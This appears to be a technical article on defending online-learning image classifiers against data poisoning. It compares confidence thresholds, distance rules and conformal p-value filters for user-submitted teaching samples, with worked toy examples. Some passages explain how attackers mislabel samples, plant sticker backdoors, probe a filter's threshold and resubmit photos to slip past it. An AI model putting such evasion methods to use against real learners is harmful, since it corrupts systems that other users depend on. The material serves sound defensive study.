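# Conformal rejection of out-of-distribution teaching samples as a defence against poisoning in online learning

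## Online learning from taught examples, and how it can be poisoned

An online learner updates its parameters or stored examples as new data arrive, whereas most machine-learning models are trained once on a fixed dataset. If the data come from the public, some people may try to poison the model by supplying training examples chosen to make it err. One defence is to filter the examples before the learner uses them, comparing each one with data the operator trusts and rejecting it if it looks too different. Conformal rejection is a form of this defence that decides what counts as too different by ranking the new example's strangeness among that of trusted examples.

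### A classifier that its users teach

Some object recognisers can already be taught by their users. *ORBIT* (2021), a dataset built for people who are blind or have low vision, describes one in which developers train a general model, a user films a few personal objects, and the adapted model then names those objects in new scenes. *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (2022) covers phones that learn to recognise everyday objects from a few photos.

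Each of these recognisers serves one person. Thousands of people could instead share a single image classifier for household objects. If it mislabels a mug as a bowl, a user can send the photo back with the right label. Users can also teach it new objects, such as an air fryer, by sending a photo with the name. A photo sent with its label is called a teaching sample. The operator has trusted photos from before the launch but knows very little about the people who send the rest.

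The standard way to learn from such a stream is online gradient descent, the rule that Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, used for their learner:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇ℓ(θ(t), x, y)

Here θ(t) denotes the model's parameters at step t, x the input and y its label. The loss ℓ measures how badly the current parameters fit that label. Its gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the update moves the parameters in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets the step size.

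As a toy example of poisoning, suppose a learner separates mugs (y = +1) from bowls (y = −1) using a single feature x, roughly the amount of handle in the photo. A typical mug has x = 1, and the learner has reached θ = 2. Under the logistic loss, ℓ = log(1 + exp(−yθx)), the model gives a typical mug an 88% chance of being a mug. If an attacker then submits a typical mug labelled "bowl", an update with learning rate η = 0.5 lowers θ to 1.56 and that chance to 83%.

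Even after that small change, it takes six correctly labelled mugs in a row to bring θ back to 2, because the model already predicts their labels and each one therefore changes θ only slightly. A more unusual photo has a much larger effect. With x = 3 and the label "bowl", one sample moves θ from 2 to 0.50, and a second moves it to −0.73, at which point the classifier labels ordinary mugs as bowls.

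A simpler learner uses a neural network to turn each photo into a list of numbers, called its features, and stores the mean features of each class. It gives a new photo the label of the class with the nearest mean. *MAUPITI* (2026) applies this method on a small infrared sensor, where each labelled sample updates the mean of its class and adding a class only requires storing another mean. According to *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025), a refined version that uses the frozen features of a large pretrained model can match the accuracy of a model trained on all the data at once.

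If a class mean p is based on k samples, adding a sample with features h changes the mean to (k·p + h)/(k + 1). Suppose nine mugs average 2 on some scale and the bowls average 8, so the dividing line is at 5. A photo at 12 labelled "mug" raises the mug average to (9 × 2 + 12)/10 = 3 and moves the line to 5.5, so any bowl between 5 and 5.5 is now classified as a mug. After 99 correctly labelled mugs with the same average, the photo would have raised the average only to 2.1. A new class has no earlier samples to limit the shift, so its first sample sets its average.

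The two learners are closely related. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) estimates a mean by gradient descent on the squared distance. Without the paper's added defences, a new data point z changes the estimate θ to (1 − η)θ + ηz. With η = 0.1, the photo at 12 moves the mug average from 2 to 3 whether it arrives tenth or thousandth. A fixed rate lets the learner keep following change, but it also means the average never becomes harder to shift.

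### What the attacker wants

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, sorts poisoning by its aim. An availability attack degrades the model for everyone, making the household classifier useless. A targeted attack changes the answer for a few chosen inputs, such as one manufacturer's kettle. A backdoor attack teaches the model a hidden trigger. For example, the attacker puts a small sticker on many different objects and labels them all "mug". The model then classifies anything with the sticker as a mug, but gives its usual answers for photos without it. A backdoor attacker also needs some control over what the camera sees later, because someone has to attach the sticker.

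Poisoning is harder to notice when it aims to cause only specific errors. In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019) attacked a classifier that learned online to recognise handwritten digits. Poisoned samples made up about a tenth of the stream. With no defence in place, confusion between 6 and 9 rose from 12% to 25%. The overall error rate rose much less because the other eight digits were unaffected, so an operator who watched only the overall rate could have missed the attack.

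A model that trains once, in private, is hard to poison. An online learner lacks that protection, and the real cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe all involve systems that kept updating after release. Users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay corrupted it in less than 24 hours in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter. Someone fed the malware-scanning service VirusTotal near-copies of a ransomware family until it misclassified the family.

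### What the attacker controls and knows

In the household classifier, whoever teaches supplies both the photo and the label, which gives an attacker a lot of power. In other systems, the label comes from another party, as when antivirus software labels the files that people upload. The attacker must then do the damage with correctly labelled inputs, which is called clean-label poisoning. An operator could impose the same limit on the household classifier by paying staff to label every photo.

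Timing also matters in online learning, because the order of the samples affects the result. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) distinguished two settings. A semi-online attacker cares only about the final model, while a fully-online attacker tries to maximise the sum of the errors made throughout learning. In the paper, both attackers know the whole stream in advance, including its order, and may alter up to K samples. Wang and Chaudhuri found that learners whose learning rate falls quickly suffer more, presumably because later honest samples then produce updates too small to undo the harm.

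Wang and colleagues later made the fully-online attacker more realistic by letting it see the stream only up to the present and insert samples only at positions fixed beforehand. The semi-online attacker still knows the whole stream and may insert up to K samples anywhere. The weaker, fully-online attacker fits the household classifier better, since nobody knows which photos other users will send tomorrow.

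The attacker's share of the stream does not reliably predict the damage. Wang and colleagues prove this with two small cases in which the attacker adds one sample for every ten honest ones and the filter rejects only inputs of length greater than 1. In the easy case, the only feature is 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. The attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the honest examples. In the hard case, there are 10,000 features and each honest example carries information about just one of them, so it corrects a single weight, while a poisoned sample can shift all 10,000 weights slightly. With probability above 0.99, the attacker causes errors on at least half of the first million honest examples.

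Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, point out that many standard defences assume only a small fraction of the data is poisoned, but a model that learns in stages can receive one small stage entirely from an attacker. Their attacker has no access to the model and sees the data of only one stage. It degrades the images in that stage with ordinary corruptions such as blur and leaves the labels correct. These images did not hurt accuracy on other classes when the model trained on all classes together, but when it trained in stages, accuracy fell on classes learned both before and after the attack. The models in this study make many passes over each stage, so the effect may differ in size for a classifier that learns from one photo at a time.

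The last dimension is the attacker's knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, black-box attackers, who know almost nothing and can at most send queries, and grey-box attackers, who fall in between. For a defence, knowledge of the filter matters most. An adaptive attacker knows how the filter works and designs samples to pass it.

Bose and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who watches every update and chooses the next sample in response. They grant that this may seem unrealistic, but they want to bound the worst case, and they note that outsiders can sometimes infer a model's hidden parameters from its predictions alone. Similarly, anyone can submit photos to the household classifier, see which ones change its answers and work out roughly where the filter's rejection threshold lies.

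### Where the filter sits

The filter scores each teaching sample before the learner uses it and compares the score with a threshold. If the filter accepts the sample, the learner updates its parameters; otherwise, they stay the same. The accepted region, which Wang and colleagues call the feasible set, is the set of input and label pairs that pass. It consists of pairs rather than inputs alone because an ordinary photo can have an absurd label.

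| | The filter accepts | The filter refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate sample** | The learner gains a correction or a new object | **False rejection**: the learner misses something it should have learned |
| **Poisoned sample** | **False admission**: the attacker gets to move the model | The model stays as it was |

The table counts all samples equally, but some affect the learner more than others. Refusing the hundredth photo of a mug changes almost nothing, while refusing the first photo of an air fryer prevents the system from learning that class. Similarly, a wrongly admitted sample may have little effect when averaged with a hundred photos, but it may define a class if it is the only member.

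An operator can run trusted photos through the filter to estimate how often it will wrongly reject legitimate samples that resemble them. There is no comparable test for false admissions, because an adaptive attacker chooses samples after studying the filter.

Collinge and colleagues reject a sample when the model gives its label too little probability. They note that a lax threshold lets in more poison, while a strict one stops the learner from adapting to natural change. A strict filter can even help the attacker. In both of the small cases above, every honest input has length exactly 1, so a filter that rejects anything longer than 0.9 would reject all the honest samples and leave only the attacker's to train the model.

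### New objects, changed objects and hostile ones

A sample is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not come from the distribution that produced the trusted data. An OOD sample can come from an honest or a dishonest sender. The first air fryer is OOD, and so is a folding silicone mug, which is a changed form of a known object. Both are legitimate novelties, and users are allowed to teach the classifier so that it can learn such objects.

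Concept drift is a change over time in the inputs, as when a new phone camera renders colours differently, or in the relation between inputs and labels, as when people start calling mugs "tumblers". After enough drift, routine samples look unusual beside trusted photos from last year.

These filters assume that poisoned samples tend to differ from normal ones. They often do, like the photo at x = 3 in the toy case, but an honest sample can look just as odd. *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* notes that blind users can almost never see the training images they provide, so a badly framed photo from such a user may score as stranger than anything an attacker would send. The filter has even less information about a new class, because no trusted example has that label, so a fake class looks as unfamiliar as a real one. Poisoned samples can also look ordinary.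 An attacker who knows the accepted region can stay inside it and send many samples to compensate for the weaker effect of each.

Some of this difficulty may be impossible to defend against. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study models that learn from a sequence of tasks, each a batch of data, with a penalty that keeps each updated model close to the previous one. If an attacker can poison a constant share of the tasks and shift their data in a consistent direction, then for some problems no choice of penalty guarantees that the model converges, because the poisoned shifts become statistically indistinguishable from legitimate ones.

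Hu and Duan also describe an attribution dilemma: a sudden large update may come from a poisoned task, or from a clean one repairing a model that was already corrupted. Their defender tunes penalties and judges whole tasks, so the theorem does not directly cover a filter that judges single samples against a trusted store. The result also depends on how often the attacker poisons tasks. If the number of poisoned tasks stays fixed however long the stream runs, they recover a convergence guarantee by checking each pair of consecutive updates in a way that cancels the influence of earlier tasks.

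## Refusing samples by model confidence or distance

A classifier already computes a probability for every label it knows, so a cheap filter can look up the probability of the label that the user submitted. Collinge and colleagues refuse a sample (x, y) when

f_y(x, w) < β

where w denotes the model's parameters just before the sample arrives, f_y is the probability the model gives to label y, and β is a threshold below 1. They assume that the learner has already reached a fairly stable state, since the probabilities of a barely trained model mean little.

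At θ = 2, the toy learner that separates mugs from bowls assigns the label "bowl" a probability of 0.2% for the photo at x = 3, so a filter with β = 0.1 refuses the photo with that label. For a typical mug at x = 1, the same wrong label has a probability of 12%, so the sample passes. Training on it lowers θ to 1.56 and raises the label's probability to 17%, so the next copy passes by a wider margin. Six copies in a row push θ below zero, and the learner then classifies typical mugs as bowls.

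Collinge and colleagues tested the rule with β = 0.1 against their attack on the digits 6 and 9. The classifier was a logistic regression trained online on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in batches of 32. Without the filter, the attack raised the confusion between the two digits from 12% to 25%. The filter prevented this rise and did no visible harm when there was no attacker.

The attack in this test was not designed to pass the filter, since nothing in the procedure kept the probability of the label above β. It was strong in other ways. The attacker had the defender's training data, adjusted each image's pixels in the direction that most increased the model's error after the next update, and crafted each image against a copy of the model that had already learned from the earlier poison. Collinge and colleagues say that the rule can work against "aggressive" attacks and would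 force attackers to be more subtle and persistent.

### How far one accepted sample can move the model

The rule limits each update less than the MNIST result might suggest. A classifier usually computes a raw score z_k for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, f_k = exp(z_k)/Σ_j exp(z_j). The usual loss is cross-entropy, ℓ = −ln f_y. Differentiating it with respect to the label's own logit gives

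∂ℓ/∂z_y = f_y − 1

so the gradient on that logit has size 1 − f_y. Without a filter, this size can approach 1. With β = 0.1 it can still reach 0.9, and the loss can reach −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. Ten samples at that limit pull on the label's logit as hard as nine samples at the unfiltered maximum.

Raising β to 0.5 lowers the largest gradient to 0.5 and the largest loss to 0.69. In the toy learner, the filter then blocks every attempt to get mugs classified as bowls, because only a sample whose label has a probability below 0.5 can lower θ.

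But it also blocks every correction. A label with a probability above 0.5 is always the model's first choice, so if the model mistakes a mug for a bowl, the user's correct label fails the test. The learner can still adapt gradually, for example by learning from a silicone mug that it already recognises with 55% confidence, but users cannot directly correct its mistakes. The model has no output for a new class such as "air fryer", so the rule cannot accept the first sample at any β above zero. The operator would need a separate way to admit new classes.

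Even with β = 0.5, an accepted sample can still change a weight a lot, because the update also depends on the size of the input. Suppose the toy learner has a second feature, brightness, whose weight is still 0. An attacker sends a photo with a handle value of 0 and a brightness of 10, labelled "bowl". The model gives that label a probability of exactly 0.5, so the photo passes. With a learning rate of 0.5, the brightness weight falls by 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5. A typical mug with a handle value of 1 and a brightness of 1 now scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the model classifies it as a bowl. Pixel values are capped, so a real photo could not be arbitrarily bright, but the confidence rule itself does not limit the size of the input.

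### Distance from trusted examples

Distance rules do limit the input. Wang and colleagues studied the following ones for a classifier with two classes, + and −:

- The **norm rule** accepts a sample if ‖x‖ ≤ R, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector.
- The **centroid rule** accepts it if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ τ, where μ_y is the mean of the trusted examples with label y.
- The **slab rule** accepts it if |(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ(x − μ_y)| ≤ τ. This measures how far the sample lies from the centre of its class, counting only the direction that runs from one class centre to the other.

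The norm bound still applies alongside the centroid and slab rules. Wang and colleagues compute the class centres from clean data that the attacker cannot change, so, unlike under the confidence rule, accepting a poisoned sample does not make it easier for the next one to pass.

To compare the rules, suppose typical mugs have a handle value of 1 and a brightness of 1, written (1, 1), and typical bowls are at (−1, 1). The difference between the centres is then (2, 0). Every photo below arrives labelled "bowl".

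| Photo | Norm | Distance to bowl centre | Slab score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mug (1, 1) | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Real bowl in bright light (−1, 3) | 3.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Overexposed photo (0, 10) | 10 | 9.1 | 2 |

The norm rule ignores the label, so it cannot detect that the mug is mislabelled. The centroid rule uses the label but weights all differences equally, and here it cannot separate the mislabelled mug from an honest photo taken in bright light. The slab rule ignores brightness because the two classes do not differ in it. With τ = 3 and R = 5, the slab rule and the norm bound together accept the bright bowl and refuse the other two.

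Wang and colleagues also prove that an attacker can poison the model quickly under the norm rule alone. The slab rule did best in their experiments, but it needs exactly two centres. A household classifier with hundreds of classes would need a way to choose which pairs of centres to compare. Neither the centroid rule nor the slab rule can score the first photo of a new class, because that class has no centre yet.

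### Harm to held-out examples

A filter can also measure how training on a sample affects the model. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), and it partly inspired the confidence rule. To judge an email, the defence draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from an initial pool, trains the spam filter once with the email and once without it, and compares the errors on the validation messages. It repeats this five times and refuses the email if the average harm is large.

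Nelson and colleagues tested it against dictionary attacks, in which the attacker sends emails containing a huge number of ordinary words. The spam filter learns to associate those words with spam, so legitimate emails that use them look like spam. Training on an attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, whereas training on an ordinary spam email reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these numbers caught every attack email without refusing any of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

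The tiny training set probably helped, because one email among 21 has a visible effect that it wouldn't have among 10,000. It also reduces computation, since the defence has to train several models for each candidate email. For a large image classifier, an operator would more likely make a trial update and undo it if accuracy fell, but one photo might change accuracy too little to measure.

The defence failed against focused attacks, which aim to block one future email, such as a competitor's bid. The damage may not show up in the validation messages, because the target is not among them. The household classifier could likewise miss an attack on one manufacturer's kettle if no trusted photo showed that kettle. A sticker backdoor would be just as hard to detect, since the trusted photos contain no stickers. However, this kind of test can accept a legitimate new class, because it only checks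 whether the sample damages performance on the old ones.

### High confidence far from the data

Models are often confident about strange inputs, which makes the confidence rule less reliable as a test for them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a large family of neural networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The units in a ReLU network pass positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and acts as a linear function within each.

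As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In that region, each logit has the form α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The gaps between the logits grow linearly with α, and the largest softmax probability approaches 100%. This happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by a constant, does not prevent it, because a larger α cancels the division.

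Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to photos. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they scaled up random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident, then brought the pixel values back into the valid range. On each of four image datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%.

Training can reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images, including noise adjusted to provoke high confidence. That share then fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos of animals and vehicles, but average confidence on photos from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other classes, stayed at 76%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) added an extra class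 to the network and proved that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes far from the data.

How much this matters for poisoning depends on the learner. An attacker can submit a meaningless image with the label the model scores highest and pass the filter at almost any β. If the learner uses cross-entropy, this achieves little because 1 − f_y is close to zero, which makes the update tiny.

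A learner that stores class means has no such protection. In the earlier example, nine mugs average 2 and the bowls average 8. A photo at −6 labelled "mug" is closer to the mugs than to the bowls, so a model that derives its probabilities from those distances assigns that label a probability close to 1. Accepting the photo moves the mug average to (9 × 2 − 6)/10 = 1.2 and the dividing line from 5 to 4.6, so the learner classifies some real mugs as bowls. A centroid rule would flag the photo because it is 8 units from the mug average.

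### Recent tests of confidence and distance

Most recent research on these scores concerns OOD detection, where a system must recognise unfamiliar inputs without seeing a submitted label. The error rates from this research show how well each score does that, but they do not carry over directly to a filter for teaching samples, which can also check whether the label fits.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that confidence measures uncertainty about which known label to assign, not whether the input is familiar. They tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, scores based on the models' outputs accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

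A confidence threshold can also reject familiar samples. Images containing several objects received much less confident predictions, even though they came from the same distribution as the training data. Given an honest photo of a mug beside a bowl, the household classifier could split the probability between the two labels, and the photo would fail a strict threshold.

Part of the problem is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives two sets of logits, (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50), that both produce a top probability of 0.70, because the second is roughly the first with 0.4 added to each entry. Some detectors keep this information by using the largest logit directly or by combining all the logits into an energy score. These were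 among the scores that Li and colleagues tested, so keeping the information does not solve the problem.

Another option is to measure distance between the features a network computes just before its logits. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction according to how much the training features vary along it. This can work only if the features capture what makes the new object different. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, and got an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped.

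The features of a large pretrained model should suffer less from this, since they capture many more distinctions. Li and colleagues found that increasing scale helps, but the improvement is slow. Even with features from the largest model they tested, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images had an error of over 5% in separating them on a difficult benchmark.

The best score also depends on the kind of out-of-distribution sample. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) compared several scores on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in the same format. One was a conformity score, which measures how well each pixel fits the training statistics for its position and is a different method from conformal prediction. The table gives the AUROC for some of the detectors.

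| Score | Clothing, after training on digits | Digits, after training on clothing | Digits with corrupted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.883 | 0.805 | 0.631 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.743 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.994 | 0.973 | 0.588 |
| Pixel conformity | 1.000 | 0.481 | 1.000 |

Both feature distances were better than confidence at detecting samples from the wrong dataset. The nearest-neighbour distance largely missed corrupted pixels, probably because the network had learned features that change little with such noise. Pixel conformity was perfect in two tests and slightly worse than guessing in the other, where the digits' pixels stayed within the range covered by the clothing images. An attacker who knows which score the filter uses could look for the kind of unusual sample it misses.

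*CORE* (2026) reports that the performance of feature distances depends heavily on the network's architecture. It also describes how, in high-dimensional spaces, a few training points can become the nearest neighbours of many inputs, which makes unfamiliar inputs look deceptively close to the training data. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), confidence and distance scores both perform worse when all the training images come from one narrow domain, such as medical scans or industrial inspection.

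### Why the same threshold refuses different shares

A threshold such as β = 0.1 is stricter for some models than for others. If a model is completely unsure which of ten digits a sample shows, it gives each digit a probability of 0.1, and the sample just passes. A model that is equally unsure among 200 household objects gives each label a probability of 0.005, so the filter refuses the sample.

The same β can also refuse different shares of honest samples in different classes. Suppose the model gives "mug" a probability of at least 0.5 for 98% of honest mug photos, but gives "stockpot" at least 0.5 for only 60% of honest stockpot photos, because stockpots resemble saucepans. A filter with β = 0.5 then refuses 2% of the honest mug photos and 40% of the honest stockpot photos. Updating the model changes both shares, even if β stays the same.

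A confidence threshold cannot separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs that have the same score. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) notes that the top softmax probability can be exactly 1.0 for some inputs of both kinds.

Wang and colleagues set each threshold at a percentile of the scores of clean examples instead of choosing a raw value. With a tenth of the stream poisoned, the error was mostly lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples, which meant refusing 30% or 10% of the honest data. They took the percentiles from the clean part of the stream, which a real operator could not identify. The operator would have to use trusted photos instead, and could set a separate percentile for each class so that mugs and stockpots face similar refusal rates. With only 20 trusted photos of stockpots, however, the strangest 10% is just two photos,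 so the filter could refuse a share of new stockpots quite different from 10%.

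## How a conformal filter accepts or refuses a sample

Conformal prediction also sets its threshold from trusted examples, but its ranking rule provably limits the average share of honest samples refused, even with few trusted examples.

### From support vectors to p-values

In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) described an early form of the method for support vector machines. These classifiers draw a boundary between two classes. Its position depends on only some of the training examples, called support vectors, which lie close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

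To classify a new image, the method adds it to the training set with each of the two possible labels in turn and refits the boundary. Suppose only 5% of all the examples are support vectors when the image is labelled "2". If "2" were the true label, the image would be like any other example and have a 5% chance of being a support vector. So if it is one, either the label is wrong or something fairly unlikely has happened.

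Gammerman and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 800 images of handwritten 2s and 7s and tested it on 100 more. They measured how plausible each test image was as a 2 and as a 7, and called the higher value its possibility. The machine correctly classified all 93 images with a possibility of 1. Six images had a much lower possibility, averaging 0.09, and these included the only one it misclassified. A low possibility was therefore a sign that the image itself was unusual, whatever its label.

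This version has only two degrees of strangeness, depending on whether an example is a support vector. Vovk (2025) calls this version binary conformal prediction in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*. The general method, which accepts any numerical score, followed in 1999.

Both versions refit the model for every new example and every possible label, which is far too slow for a neural network. The version that most people now use trains the model once and holds back some examples for comparison. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024), in *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, give its formula, which a filter for teaching samples can use as follows:

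1. Divide the trusted photos into a training set and a calibration set of n photos.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is higher for stranger samples. The score may use the trained model, but the model must not have trained on the calibration set.
3. Compute the scores s₁, …, sₙ of the calibration photos.
4. When a teaching sample arrives, compute its score s.
5. Compute the conformal p-value, p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s)/(n + 1).
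6. Refuse the sample if p ≤ α, where α is the significance level.

Step 2 matters because a model usually fits the examples it trained on better than new ones. If it had trained on the calibration photos, their scores would be too low, and honest new photos would look strange by comparison.

Suppose there are 99 calibration photos and α = 0.05. If three of them score at least as high as the new sample, then p = (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04 and the filter refuses it. If seven do, p = 0.08 and the filter accepts it.

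With these numbers, the filter refuses a sample exactly when its score is higher than the fifth-highest calibration score. In *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich therefore describes this form of conformal prediction as almost equivalent to learning a threshold. The percentile rule that Wang and colleagues used is very similar, but the conformal version adds an exact rule for choosing the threshold when the calibration set is small, and a proof of what it achieves.

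### Why it refuses at most a share α of familiar samples

The proof assumes that the new sample is exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that the n + 1 samples were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition, but independence is not required. For example, the cards in a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though each card drawn changes what can come next.

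Let R be the number of the n + 1 scores that are at least as high as the new sample's, including its own. Then p = R/(n + 1), and the filter refuses the sample when R ≤ k, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

We can compute R in the same way for each of the n + 1 samples and group those with R ≤ k. Every member of the group scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring member, so that member's R is at least the size of the group. Its R is also at most k, so the group has at most k members.

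Because all orders were equally likely, the new sample is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 samples. This gives the false-rejection bound, since the new sample falls in the group with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

The proof does not require a good score. If the filter gave every sample a random score, it would still refuse at most 5% of familiar samples at α = 0.05, but it would refuse poisoned ones at the same rate. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, distinguish validity, which follows automatically from exchangeability, from usefulness, which depends on the score. The bound also does not cover samples that an attacker has chosen, since they need not be exchangeable with any others.

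The 1 in the numerator counts the new sample itself. Some filters leave it out. *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders* (Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues, 2021), for example, divides the number of higher calibration scores by n. This makes little difference when n is large. With nine calibration photos, however, an honest new photo has a 10% chance of being the strangest of the ten. Its p-value is then 0/9 = 0, so the filter refuses it at any α, and the false-rejection rate is at least 10%. With the 1 included, the p-value is 1/10 and the photo passes at α = 0.05.

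Ties make the filter more lenient, because a calibration score equal to the new one counts in the sample's favour. If many photos share the highest score, the filter may refuse far fewer than 5% of honest samples. Gammerman and Vovk describe a smoothed p-value that breaks ties at random and brings the rate to exactly α:

p = (number of scores > s + η × number of scores = s)/(n + 1)

Both counts include the new sample, and η is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. A smoothed filter could refuse a photo and then accept an identical copy, so anyone who can resubmit photos gets several chances.

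### Small classes have no protection

With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new sample is stranger than all of them. The filter therefore needs at least 19 calibration examples to refuse any sample at α = 0.05, and at least 99 at α = 0.01.

This matters most when the filter compares each sample only with calibration photos of its labelled class. If the operator has five trusted photos of air fryers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, so even a photo of a shoe labelled "air fryer" passes at α = 0.05. Raising α to 0.17 would let the filter refuse the shoe, but it could also refuse one in six correctly labelled air fryer photos. Smoothing helps only a little, because the shoe's p-value becomes η/6, which gives it a 30% chance of being refused at α = 0.05, and the attacker can send it again.

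At 19 calibration photos per class, a household classifier with 200 classes needs 3,800 trusted photos, and the operator can't use any of them to train the model. Photos that users send later can't count toward that total unless someone checks them first.

Vovk calls the lower limit on the p-value the fundamental limitation of conformal prediction. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* reviews a result by Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman showing that assuming independent samples, rather than merely exchangeable ones, gains little power when the task is to choose between labels. Vovk adds that the difference between the two assumptions might well matter for anomaly detection, which is closer to what a filter does.

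### The rate for one calibration set

The bound of α holds on average over calibration sets as well as new samples. An operator usually draws one calibration set and keeps using it, so the share of honest samples that the filter refuses depends partly on which set was drawn. If the calibration photos happen to be very ordinary, the threshold is too low and the filter refuses too many honest samples.

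*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that this share has an exact Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution when the samples are independent and the scores have no ties. Here ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down, so with n = 99 and α = 0.05 the distribution is Beta(5, 95).

For a random calibration photo, the share of all honest photos that would score higher is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The filter's threshold is the fifth-highest of the 99 calibration scores, so its false-rejection rate is the fifth-smallest of 99 such shares. The fifth-smallest of 99 uniform random numbers has a Beta(5, 95) distribution, so the false-rejection rate does too.

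The mean of this distribution is 5/100 = 5%. Its variance is (5 × 95)/(100² × 101) ≈ 0.00047, so the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets of this size give a rate above 5%, and 2.5% give a rate above 10%.

The spread shrinks as the calibration set grows:

| Calibration photos | Mean rate at α = 0.05 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 4.8 points |
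| 99 | 5% | 2.2 points |
| 999 | 5% | 0.7 points |

With the minimum of 19 calibration samples, the filter has a 14% chance of refusing more than a tenth of honest samples. This is a serious problem for a classifier with 200 classes and 19 calibration photos for each, because about 27 of the classes would probably exceed that rate.

An operator who wants more certainty that the false-rejection rate will stay below 5% can choose a smaller α. With 99 calibration photos and α = 0.02, the rate stays below 5% for 96% of calibration sets. The filter then refuses a sample only if it is stranger than at least 98 of the 99 photos, so more poisoned samples may get through.

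Bates and colleagues developed adjusted p-values that make the bound hold at every α at once for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration examples, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. With this adjustment too, a sample must be stranger before the filter refuses it.

Using the same calibration set for every sample also makes their p-values dependent on one another. If the calibration photos happen to be more typical than average, every new photo looks a little stranger than it should, and more photos don't average this out. The effect on a single decision is small, but it builds up if the operator combines many p-values to check whether a whole batch looks odd. Bates and colleagues showed this for Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values that assumes they are independent. When a large batch is three times the size of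 the calibration set, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time.

### Choosing a score

Any of the confidence and distance measures that other filters use can serve as a nonconformity score. A simple choice is 1 − f_y, where f_y is the probability that the model gives the submitted label. Dietterich lists the negative logarithm of f_y, which ranks samples in the same order and so gives identical p-values.

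With this score, the conformal filter is the confidence rule of Collinge and colleagues, except that the threshold β comes from the calibration set. If there are 99 calibration photos and α = 0.05, β is the fifth-lowest probability that the model gives to a correct label. The operator no longer has to guess what β = 0.1 will mean for a particular model. The filter keeps the confidence rule's other weaknesses, including its tendency to accept meaningless images that the model is confident about.

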